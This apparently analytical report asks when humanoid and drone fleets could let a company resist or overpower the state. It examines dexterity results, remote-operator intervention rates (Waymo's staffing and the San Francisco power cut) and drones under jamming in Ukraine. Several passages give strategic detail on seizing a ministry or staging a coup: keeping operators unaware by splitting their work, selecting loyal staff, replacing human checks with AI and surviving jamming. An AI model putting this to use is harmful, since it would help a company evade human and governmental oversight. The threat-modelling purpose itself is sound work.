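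In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several resemble work a fleet would have to do outside a factory, such as hammering in a nail, carrying a coffee table through a door with a person at the other end, taking a rubbish bag out of the house and down some steps, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. By early September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of the 15. This is noticeably slower than the first list, which was solved in three months, although a company could well be working on the second list without saying so.

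### New objects

Pete Florence, the CEO of Generalist, told Understanding AI that his company had basically solved the problem of changing backgrounds. He was less sure about changes of mechanism. A robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may not cope with a backpack that has buckles.

Liang and colleagues ran a similar test in late 2026. Their robot picked up a named object and put it in a named place 93 per cent of the time when the objects were familiar from training but in a new arrangement. With unfamiliar objects and tablecloths, success fell to 60 per cent. When the robot also had to pass the object from one hand to the other, success fell from 90 per cent with familiar objects to 47 per cent with unfamiliar objects and tablecloths. These were the best results of any model they tested, and the tests presumably still took place in a laboratory.

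A humanoid did about as well. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, tested their model on two robots with human-like upper bodies. On ALLEX, which has highly flexible hands, the model averaged 86.8 per cent on four tasks it had been trained to do, against about 40 per cent for two well-known rivals. The robot picked boxes off a moving conveyor, remembered which of three boxes a person had put something in, slid a card off a table and poured balls from a pot into a cup. The average slightly overstates its success, since the card and pouring tasks gave partial credit for unfinished attempts. The other robot, OpenArm, had the simple job of picking something up from a table and putting it down elsewhere. It succeeded 54 per cent of the time with objects that were absent from training, and equally often on a new task.

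Longer jobs make novelty much harder to handle. In a set of simulated kitchens, the same model completed 67 per cent of single-skill tasks, 19 per cent of tasks that combined several skills and that it had practised, and 5.6 per cent of combined tasks that were new. The best rival model completed 4.4 per cent of the new combined tasks.

### Why long jobs fail

Liang and colleagues broke their hand-to-hand test into stages, which shows how success falls as a job gets longer. With unfamiliar objects, the robot picked up the object in 86.7 per cent of trials, passed 61.5 per cent of those to its other hand, and correctly placed 87.5 per cent of the ones it had passed. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 46.7 per cent. The percentages fit a test of only 15 trials, with 13 objects picked up, 8 passed and 7 placed. If so, one more success or failure would have changed the overall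 rate by almost seven percentage points.

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the job, the robot completes the job with probability p to the power of n. Suppose a job has 50 steps, which is not many for replacing a gearbox. At 99 per cent reliability per step, the robot finishes the job 60.5 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it finishes 95.1 per cent of the time. This improvement is hard to see in a video of a single step, but it turns a robot that needs constant supervision into one that could be left alone for most of a shift.

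GEN-1's run of 1,800 blocks without a failure suggests that a success rate of about 99.9 per cent is already possible for a simple, rehearsed step. A run that long would happen about one time in six at that rate, and practically never at 99 per cent. Success rates with unfamiliar objects are far lower.

A robot can also do better by noticing its mistakes and trying again. Suppose it succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, notices nine in ten of its failures, and gets one more try after each of those. Its success rate per step rises to about 99.89 per cent, and the 50-step job succeeds 94.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as if the robot made a tenth as many mistakes. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of such work is recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. S1 and GEN-1.5 each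 do both to some extent. S1 often tries again after a failure, and GEN-1.5 used its free hand to remove a toy brick that had stuck to its fingers.

Current models also have trouble keeping track of a long job. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts the system's limit at about 15 minutes. Théophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI companies to supply the planning for longer jobs, while robot models handle five or ten minutes of work at a time. This seems reasonable given how capable those companies' systems have become at long software tasks. Understanding AI doubts that planning and handling will separate so cleanly, because people often change their plan when they discover something with their hands, such as a bolt that has rusted in place.

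A large fleet could make up for some unreliability with numbers. If a robot has a 52 per cent chance of opening a door, four robots trying in turn would get it open about 95 per cent of the time, provided their failures were independent. But their failures would probably be correlated, because all four would run the same model, and a handle that the first robot couldn't work would likely stop the others too. Extra robots also don't help if the first one makes the door impossible to open, for example by snapping the key off in the lock.

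### Whether hands need touch

Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* makes the best-known argument that robots are learning dexterity from the wrong data. Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, is sceptical of humanoids generally. He mainly criticised Tesla and Figure, which planned to train their robots largely on video of people using their hands.

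He begins with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, the great successes of machine learning. All three learned from huge amounts of data, but engineers first put the data into a form that suited the problem. They could do so because people had spent a long time working out how to record sound, pictures and words, and how to send them over long distances without losing what the recipient needed to understand them. But there is no standard way to record, store or play back what a hand feels, so nobody can collect that data in bulk for a robot to learn from.

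Brooks then argues that human dexterity relies on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She takes seven seconds in the first video and about four times as long in the second, where her fingertips are anaesthetised and she fumbles repeatedly.

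The match video is weaker evidence than it appears. The woman could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, so the video doesn't show what a person could do by sight alone. She did light the match, and a robot that took four times as long as a person would have been well within Holson's time limit.

Holson had made similar points about touch, which Brooks quoted with approval, and had designed his tasks partly around them. He then visited Physical Intelligence and learned that its robot had inserted the key and spread the peanut butter using only cameras, with no force sensing. "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators," he told Scientific American. He attributes the robot's success to a camera on the wrist, which is close to the fingers and can pick up forces indirectly. When the knife presses on the bread, the camera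 records the knife bending and the bread squashing.

Remote operation also suggests that simple grippers could do much more with better software. Before the robot did these tasks alone, a person did them by controlling the same gripper from a distance, with little or no sense of touch, so the gripper was evidently good enough under human control. This reasoning applies only to tasks that an operator can manage, and some were physically impossible for that robot. Its gripper was too wide to reach inside a shirtsleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool.

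Touch still seems to help with some jobs. In the pouring test on ALLEX, the robot had to stop pouring when the cup reached a certain weight, which its cameras could hardly judge. RLDX-1, which senses the forces on the robot's joints, scored 70.8 out of 100. The two competing models never completed the task, because even after a successful pour they stayed stuck in the pouring position. The models differed in other ways, so force sensing may not account for the whole gap.

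Brooks was probably wrong that robots need touch data to get as far as they have, but he may be right that they need it for the speed and reliability they still lack. The robot that spread peanut butter by eye was slow and failed about half the time across its tasks. That could be because it couldn't feel what it was doing, or because it had only a few hours of practice. GEN-1's speed on rehearsed jobs suggests that the problem was too little practice. But its training data came from people who could feel the objects through the devices they wore, so their recorded movements may reflect their sense of touch even if the recordings contain no touch data.

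### Which parts of force need hands

None of these tests pitted a robot against someone trying to stop it. Skild AI's came closest. People slid objects away from S1 as it reached for them, swapped the objects and changed the lights, and S1 still finished the task. A guard could do much more, such as throwing a coat over the robot's cameras. Slowness also matters more against an opponent. If a person needs five seconds to open a door, a robot that takes four to ten times as long gives anyone behind the door 20 to 50 seconds to wedge it shut.

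A company could start resisting enforcement in its own buildings with robots whose hands are no better than today's. Standing in a doorway, watching a street through cameras, and carrying a load that someone has strapped on all take little dexterity, and cheap drones don't need hands.

Seizing key sites requires getting through doors. Physical Intelligence's robot has gone through a self-closing door with a lever handle. It has also used a key, but it picked the key up from a table and needed both grippers to orient it. Holson's version of the key task, in which someone drops the keys into one of the robot's hands and it can use only that hand, was still open in January 2026. In a government building, robots would meet many kinds of lock, often without the keys. They could force some doors with tools or their weight, which takes less dexterity but is noisier, so surprise would be harder.

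Moving supplies, such as batteries, food and spare parts, is the task closest to what robots already do. Picking up rigid objects and packing boxes account for a large share of humanoid work today, according to Understanding AI. Current robots could do much of this work in a depot that the company laid out itself. Carrying awkward loads through somebody else's building is harder, as the coffee table on Holson's second list suggests.

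Repairing machines is probably the most demanding of these jobs. It often takes hours, the parts may be out of sight, and the damage differs from machine to machine. Repairs combine the unfamiliar objects and long sequences of steps that current models handle worst, so a fleet that had to repair itself during sustained fighting would need to come close to the full threshold.

A company would need less of this dexterity to convert its own factory to making weapons, because it would choose the room, the lighting and the parts, and could let its robots practise. GEN-1's score of 99 per cent after an hour of data is more relevant to that setting than the much lower scores with unfamiliar objects. A company might therefore be able to convert a factory well before its robots could work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

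The company would still have to show the robots what to build. Until recently, that meant having operators repeat the new job hundreds of times, and any of them might ask what it was for and tell someone. With one-shot learning, one person with a camera could be enough. For some tasks, GEN-1.5 can even follow a demonstration recorded entirely in a simulator, which a script can produce. The engineer who wrote the script would know what the job was for, but the company would have to win over only that engineer instead of a room full of operators.

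## Work without remote human operators

Once a robot has learned its job, it no longer needs the operators who recorded demonstrations, but many robots still need people to take over or give advice when the software gets stuck. A company that depends on thousands of these helpers needs their continued cooperation. The threshold is therefore an intervention rate (the number of times a robot needs a person's help per hour of work) low enough that a few loyal people could run the whole fleet.

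For the example fleet of 100,000 humanoids, "a few" might mean 50 people on duty at a time, which is one for every 2,000 robots. An outsider could test this by sending everyone else home without warning for a week and counting how many robots still did useful work. Counting the people in the control room would be easier but less informative, because a company may employ more operators than its robots need, perhaps to satisfy a regulator.

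### What "driverless" can hide

Teleoperation takes one operator for every working robot. In remote assistance, a person only answers a query from the robot or approves its plan, and the robot controls its own movement. With on-site help, someone goes to the machine to free it, tow it or shut its door. A company can call a car driverless while relying on all three, since the word only means that nobody is in the driver's seat.

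In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles and asked about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice, which the lorry follows if it can do so safely. Tesla replied that its staff can drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told Markey that it has never used remote drivers. Its staff do have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but so far they have used it only in training.

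Brooks (2026) counts three crews behind Waymo's cars in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Passengers can call customer agents from inside the car. Remote guides can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers find jobs on an app called Honk and go to the car to do what it can't do itself. They earn about $20 for a small job such as closing a door a passenger left open, according to his earlier post, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*.

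Brooks contrasts this with the warehouse robots made by his own company, Robust AI, which he says have no remote operators. Anyone working nearby can grab one of these robots and steer it by hand, so the customer's staff can provide the help. This works in a warehouse, but it would be a bad design for robots that had to keep the police out of a building.

### How many operators a fleet needs

The number of operators depends on how often the robots need help and how long each request takes:

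operators on duty = robots × minutes per request ÷ (60 × hours between requests)

Suppose each request for help takes an operator three minutes. If each of the 100,000 robots needs help once an hour, the company needs 5,000 operators on duty. If each needs help once every 100 hours, it needs 50. Filling one post around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so the company would have to employ about 21,000 people in the first case and 210 in the second.

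The formula gives an average, which works well if the robots get stuck independently of each other. When an average of 50 robots need help at once, the number will rarely rise much above 65, and a few spare operators can cover the difference. But the average doesn't help when something affects all the robots together. If every robot in the fleet requested help at the same moment, 50 operators would need 100 hours to answer them all.

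| Hours between requests | Operators on duty | Operators employed | Time to answer one request from every robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,000 | 21,000 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 500 | 2,100 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 50 | 210 | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 | 21 | 1,000 hours |

The first and last columns match because a company that staffs for average demand has just enough operators to help each robot once in the usual interval between its requests. As the robots improve and the company lets operators go, the fleet will therefore be stuck for longer when all the robots need help together. This matters for the use of force because a police raid or a siege would put thousands of robots in an unfamiliar situation at the same time.

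### Waymo's remote staff

Robotaxis are the best-measured case. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. At that ratio, the example fleet would need about 2,300 operators on duty, nearly 50 times as many as the threshold allows.

The fleet has grown since then. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts it at 4,488 cars in late November. Even if Waymo still had only 70 agents, each would cover only 64 cars. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. With the same 70 agents, each would cover 286 cars, still far short of 2,000.

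These ratios don't show how often people step in, because many cars are parked or charging at any given time and some agents do other work, such as talking to the police after a collision. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, says that all seven companies refused to disclose this rate. Waymo told Markey that it was confidential.

The staffing limits how many requests agents can answer. If an answer takes half a minute, 70 agents who never paused could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one from each of 3,000 cars every 21 minutes. The true rate must be lower, since agents do pause. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. This suggests that the cars could manage with less help than they request.

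A low rate could also mean that a car doesn't recognise when it needs help. Rivers reports that Waymo's November recalls followed eleven incidents in six weeks in which its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Cars had also failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, and one had tried to overtake a rolling police roadblock on the hard shoulder. No one was hurt in the closed lanes. A car that asked for help only when its software was unsure might well send no request in any of these situations, which would make the company's statistics look better.

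Companies have a strong commercial reason to reduce how often humans intervene. In his January scorecard, Brooks predicts that the rate of human intervention will be the key metric for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they are profitable. A company could therefore approach this threshold just by trying to cut its wage bill.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote human agent that it was safe to cross, and waited for the reply.

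Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the first lights failed at about noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, so agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to collect the remaining cars.

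The local transport authority, SFCTA (2026), writes instead that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar figure. Both seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published within days, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and blames the delays on a "concentrated spike" in requests. As a rough calculation, suppose half of the 829 cars were moving at once and each needed a one-minute confirmation from an agent every five minutes. San Francisco alone would then have needed 83 agents, more than Waymo had on duty for all its cities two months later.

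Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and apparently no software failure in the cars. Brooks partly blames the software, because he thinks the confirmation request was a debugging feature that Waymo should no longer have needed by the time it deployed cars on this scale. More importantly, both think Waymo hadn't prepared for so many cars needing people at once.

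Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, KQED reports. At a hearing in March, Waymo apologised but would not disclose its ratio of operators to cars or how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies.

Waymo caused this disruption by accident, which suggests that a fleet can obstruct a government without any operators. A humanoid that stops in a corridor to wait for an operator's answer still blocks the corridor if the operator refuses to reply. A company that only wanted to resist enforcement on its own premises could therefore do so with robots far below this threshold, but seizing a ministry would require robots that can keep moving without an answer.

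Since the power cut, Waymo has mainly tried to reduce requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights sets off an alert. This should work for the next power cut, but a company can only prepare this way for situations it has thought of. Police who wanted to confuse a fleet could keep inventing new ones, such as smoke, mirrors or a net across the stairs.

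A company could quickly reduce how often its robots request help from remote operators by letting them act at lower confidence. A robotaxi waits for confirmation because a wrong guess could kill someone, but an owner willing to break the law might accept many wrong guesses. The request rate of a careful taxi business therefore probably overstates how many operators a reckless owner would need.

### Teleoperated humanoids

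Humanoids are much further from the threshold than robotaxis. In October 2024 Tesla had several Optimus robots serve drinks at a party, where Musk told the guests Optimus was "not a canned video". The robots were really there, but according to Understanding AI, people were pretty clearly controlling them remotely, because Tesla's software wasn't yet good enough to tend a bar.

In his January scorecard, Brooks wrote that humanoid makers had used teleoperation in every in-person demonstration of handling objects, and that their plans for customers' homes all involved a remote operator. Robot arms, at least, have since been demonstrated without one. At a trade fair in March 2026, Generalist had a pair of arms put a phone into its box and take it out again, after only a few days of preparation.

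Working without remote operators is harder in homes. Understanding AI reported that by early September a couple of companies had announced plans to start putting robots into homes by the end of 2026. The newsletter expected these deployments to be small and some to rely heavily on teleoperation. One of the companies, 1X, makes a light humanoid with legs and excludes families with young children from its testing programme. If Brooks's description of the industry's plans still holds, 1X's robots will have remote operators too.

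Robots in factories and warehouses seem to depend on teleoperation much less, because companies choose jobs with little variety and put a lot of effort into setting up each site. People still help these robots beforehand, as when Galbot trains its robot on a new product, but the intervention rate doesn't include that help. If a company sent the same robots into a government building, nobody would have prepared the building for them.

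Suppose each humanoid handles 20 unfamiliar objects an hour and fails with 40 per cent of them, as the robot in Liang and colleagues' simplest test did. If each failure takes three minutes of an operator's help, each robot needs 24 minutes of help an hour, and the example fleet of 100,000 robots needs 40,000 operators on duty. If people had to teleoperate all the robots all the time, the fleet would need 100,000 operators on duty and about 420,000 on the payroll, which is roughly the number of active-duty soldiers in the US Army.

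Outsiders can't easily check how much a humanoid relies on remote operators, and companies have little reason to disclose this. Senator Markey's questions to Tesla covered its robotaxis but not its humanoid, Optimus.

### Operators as a check on their employer

Remote operators, like the rest of a company's staff, can refuse orders or tell outsiders what the company is doing. A court can also order them directly to stop assisting a fleet. An operator in Arizona who carried on after such an order would risk jail, and might not think a promised bonus was worth that risk.

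A single refusal makes almost no difference to a fleet with 5,000 operators on duty, because another operator can take the robot's request. Refusals matter once enough operators stop work that requests come in faster than the rest can answer them. But a single leak could be enough to warn the government. If each person who knew of a plan had a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing it, independently of the others, a group of 210 would keep the secret 81 per cent of the time, while a group of 21,000 would practically never keep it.

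In reality the chances are not independent, because a company can choose whom to trust. This makes needing only a few people even more valuable to it. By hiring slowly and paying well, a chief executive could probably find 210 people who would follow him into almost anything. He couldn't find 21,000 that way, and he would have to approach so many people that the search would expose him.

Operators can also disrupt a fleet by deliberately giving wrong answers. The companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice, but his office's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. An operator who didn't want to refuse openly could give incorrect information on purpose, sending robots down the wrong corridor and blaming the camera.

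### Operators who see very little

Remote operators can act as a check only if they understand what they are part of. That is hardest for an operator in another country who sees through one robot's camera for a few seconds at a time. Waymo already organises its remote assistance in much this way. About half of its agents work in the Philippines for outside vendors. An interaction typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a general pool to take a request from another car. Waymo bans personal phones on the operations floor and logs everything the agents do. It gave Senator Ed Markey ordinary reasons for these measures, mostly safety and security.

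Suppose a company ran its humanoids like this and sent 3,000 of them into a ministry at night. An operator in Manila might see a dim hallway with a desk across it, and a question about whether the robot should go round or over. Nothing on the screen would identify the building. If she felt uneasy and logged out, the system would pass her work to someone else, and if a whole centre shut down, it would pass the work to another centre. She couldn't photograph the screen, and an American judge would have no direct power over her.

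Even so, a company that relied on remote human agents to help its robots seize a ministry could easily lose their help. An agent who sees one hallway learns very little, but a roomful of agents who have spent an hour looking at overturned desks and shouting guards will work out what is happening when they talk during their break, if they haven't already learned it from the news. The agents also work for a separate company, whose managers have their own reputation to protect and whose government could order them to stop. Waymo handles its most complex cases only in the United States, where courts have jurisdiction over the staff, and almost every case in the seizure of a ministry would be complex.

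A company staging a coup might need its operators for only one night, and if their work were split into small pieces, they might not realise what was happening until the robots had taken the building. In a fight that lasted weeks, they would certainly know. Splitting the work could therefore weaken the operators' check on a coup while leaving their check on sustained fighting mostly intact. The total number of operators also overstates how many people could stop a coup, because only those who see enough of the fleet to understand the plan in time could do so.

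### Whether AI could replace the operators

A company might not need to deceive its operators if it could replace them with AI. A model that can interpret pictures can easily decide from a camera image whether a robot should go round a desk. Waymo's cars already resolve most of their own requests for help, so a second model could presumably handle many of the rest.

A model in a data centre could answer some requests that a robot's own model can't, so not every request would need a person. A robot is limited to a small computer and a battery, whereas a data centre can run a much larger model and combine data from hundreds of robots. If a robot were stuck at a locked door, the larger model could use data from another robot that had just opened the same kind of lock. But the two models might fail in some of the same situations, and the larger one would be least reliable in situations unlike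 its training data, which are also the ones that produce a surge of requests.

Automation would handle surges better than people do, because a company can add computing power in minutes but can't train new operators that quickly. If an AI model had been answering the cars' requests for confirmation at San Francisco junctions where the traffic lights were out, there might have been no queue.

A company that replaced its remote operators with AI in a data centre would still depend on some people. A data centre has staff, and if another company owns it, that company can cut off the service or receive a court order to do so. An army could also try to jam the robots' connection to the data centre. Some problems need physical help, such as a Waymo car with a door left open, so another robot would have to be dexterous enough to fix them. Still, a company that owned its data centre might need only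 a few dozen engineers where it once needed thousands of operators. The engineers would be better paid and probably easier to select for loyalty.

This seems the strongest objection to treating operators as a check, and governments can't fully answer it by requiring companies to keep human operators. According to KQED, a California law has required companies since July 2026 to run a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. Rules like this keep operators on duty on ordinary days, but an owner who had decided to attack the state could ignore the rule and send the operators home. The fleet would then stop only if the robots couldn't work without them.

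## Work under jamming and without a network

A company that replaces its remote operators with an AI model in a data centre needs fewer people, but its robots depend more on their connection. The state can attack that connection without physically reaching the robots. A fleet crosses the jamming threshold if it keeps doing coordinated, useful work after the state has cut mobile service, jammed the control links and blocked satellite positioning.

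An outsider could test this by putting 1,000 robots into a large building they have never entered, cutting every link to the outside for three days, and jamming the links between the robots. On the second day the tester would change the conditions, for instance by bricking up a corridor the robots had been using, because otherwise a robot that only repeated its last instruction might pass. A reasonable pass mark might be 80 per cent of the work the same robots do when connected.

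A machine can need no human help and still fail such a test. Russia's Shahed-type attack drones have mostly flown preset routes without an operator, steering partly by satellite positioning. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, a news agency report apparently from late 2024, gives that figure for losses to electronic warfare over two months. (Electronic warfare, or EW, includes jamming and the broadcasting of false signals.)

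### What a connection carries

| What the connection carries | What goes wrong without it | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands | The owner can't give the robots a new task or call them back | Orders given in advance, with fallback plans |
| Satellite positioning | Drones, lorries and outdoor robots lose their place on the map | Cameras and a stored map |
| Computation | Robots lose the help of larger models in the data centre | A model on the robot's own computer |
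| Coordination | Robots search the same room twice or block each other's way | Short-range links between neighbouring robots |
| Updates | Robots keep their old software, old maps and old mistakes | Another robot brings the update on a memory card |
| Permission | Software that checks its licence with a server may stop running | A version without the check |

These failures would come at very different speeds. A robot that relied on a model in a data centre for its movements would freeze almost at once, while poor coordination might take some minutes to show. A robot could go without updates for days, and an expired licence would stop it on a date the company knew in advance. A fleet might therefore get through one night without a network but be in serious trouble a week later.

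### Why a nearby jammer wins

How strongly a jammer's signal arrives depends heavily on its distance. In free space, a transmitter that sends equally in all directions spreads its power over a sphere, and the sphere's area grows with the square of the distance. If a jammer has power J and is at distance j from the robot, and the controller has power C and is at distance c, then

jammer's strength ÷ controller's strength = (J ÷ C) × (c ÷ j)²

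If a controller 2 kilometres from a robot and a jammer 200 metres from it transmit with the same power, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger because the jammer is ten times nearer. On the ground, walls and terrain usually make signals weaken more sharply with distance than this, which increases the nearer transmitter's advantage.

The same rule helps robots that stay close together. If two robots are 5 metres apart and the jammer is 200 metres away, the jammer needs 1,600 times their power to match their signal. For robots that transmit at a tenth of a watt, that is 160 watts, and more if the jamming has to pass through a building's outer walls. An army has such jammers and can bring them closer. Still, several thousand robots inside a ministry would probably lose contact with headquarters long before they lost contact with each other.

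A transmitter can also hop between frequencies in an order that only its receiver knows. If it uses 100 channels and the jammer has to cover them all, each channel gets 1 per cent of the jammer's power, which cancels the hundredfold advantage in the first example. Molloy describes such a contest in Ukraine in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews. In 2023 most small attack drones there used two frequency bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. They later spread across a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither side has enough jammers along the front to cover it all.

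Satellite positioning is much easier to drown out, because the satellites are so far away. A GPS satellite orbits at about 20,200 kilometres. A jammer 10 kilometres from the receiver is about 2,000 times nearer, so at equal power its signal would arrive about 4 million times stronger. The satellite concentrates its beam on the Earth, which makes its signal there as strong as if it sent several hundred watts in all directions. Even so, the signal from a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away would arrive thousands of times stronger if nothing stood in between. Receivers can pick out a signal fainter than the background noise because they know its pattern, but only up to a point. An opponent can also spoof a receiver by sending false positioning signals that make it report the wrong place.

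Losing satellite positioning would hinder a humanoid less than it would a drone. Roofs and walls block much of the signal, so a robot that works indoors already has to navigate by other means. The loss would hinder the lorries that take the robots to the ministry more than the robots themselves.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most general remedy is to put the computing on the machine, but this takes energy. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) considers a drone carrying an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The chip and a spare battery would add only about 1.5 kilograms, but the drone could power the chip for only roughly ten seconds. Most drones therefore send their data to a ground station for analysis.

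A humanoid has much more energy to spare. Suppose it has a 3-kilowatt-hour battery, the middle of the range VerWey gives, and uses 500 watts for everything except its AI chip. It would run for six hours without the chip, and for two and a half with an H100 drawing its maximum of 700 watts. The company would choose a smaller chip and a smaller model, and accept that the robot would handle strange situations less well.

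Cameras can replace satellite positioning if there is something to compare their images with. Ukraine's long-range drones match the ground below them against satellite and terrain data stored on board, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A company would have more trouble getting a map of a ministry's interior, but its robots could build one as they moved through the building.

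Directional links concentrate the signal in a narrow beam, which makes them harder to jam from the side. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, works this way. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute called it almost impossible to jam. But a terminal needs a clear view of the sky, so robots deep inside a building would need a relay at the window or on the roof. A relay's signals also help an enemy find it, which is why Ukrainian crews set up their antennas well away from the operator.

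A drone can easily carry a fallback plan for jamming, but preparing one can take a lot of work. One of the simplest is a "cruise control" on a Ukrainian targeting system called VGI-9, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown out of the jammed area. At the other extreme, an operator of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drones told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, with minute-by-minute instructions. Routes for such drones often have more than 1,000 waypoints. Much of the drones' apparent independence therefore comes from work that analysts and intelligence officers did beforehand. A company seizing a ministry would need people to do similar work in secret.

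### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides by far the best evidence on how well machines work under jamming. Most of it concerns first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles and usually crashes into the target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on an FPV team in 2024 and 2025. He found the drones highly susceptible to jamming and came away somewhat disillusioned.

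Pilots told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones had a success rate of only 10 to 15 per cent on most missions. Russian units protected valuable equipment with portable jammers with a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone often lost contact with its pilot just before reaching its target. Ukraine's own jamming also frequently interfered with its drones.

Ukrainian companies responded by automating the last stretch of flight. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and flips a switch. A small computer then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the radio link fails. One company, The Fourth Law, makes a module with a camera and a computer that costs about $50 to $100. A similar kit from ZIR locks on to a target from a kilometre away and can guide the drone for up to 3 kilometres.

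Several people CSIS interviewed in the armed forces and at drone companies said such guidance raised the success rate from about 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent. If a drone costs $350 and 15 per cent of drones hit, each hit costs about $2,300. With a $75 module and a 75 per cent success rate, each hit costs about $570. The success rates are estimates, and companies that sell the modules have an interest in high figures. Resistance to jamming also can't explain the whole improvement, because the guidance removes pilots' errors and the delay on the video link as well.

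Ukraine has adopted drones with AI-enhanced autonomy quickly. Only 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered in 2024 had this capability. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that automatic targeting spread widely among short-range FPV drones in 2025 and among winged, medium-range drones in 2026. Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS, 2026) counts 130 strikes by medium-range drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026.

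A person still usually picks the target. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, cite The Fourth Law's TFL-1, which keeps going on its own if it loses its data link, but only after a human has chosen what to hit. They also mention a Ukrainian sea drone that exploded in a Romanian port after electronic warfare pushed it off course.

The other way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a cable. Since 2024 both armies have flown drones that unwind a hair-thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Nobody can jam the fibre, so soldiers have to shoot the drone down, often with shotguns. According to Molloy, these drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and have since reached 40 to 50. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports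 that reels of up to 100 kilometres are on sale in Russia, but this doesn't show that a drone can fly that far with one.

The share of fibre-guided drones in Ukraine's National Guard rose from about 20 to 70 per cent (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026). The Kyiv Independent had written in the spring that Ukraine relied far less on fibre guidance than Russia did. Both reports could be right, since the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* reported in November 2026 that Russia had extended fibre guidance to larger winged drones.

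The reel of optical fibre makes a drone heavier and less agile, and the fibre snags on trees. Around the city of Pokrovsk, so much fibre covers the ground that it wraps around vehicles' wheels and stops them. The price of a 50-kilometre reel rose from about $300 to about $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent, so the fibre can cost several times as much as a cheap radio-controlled drone.

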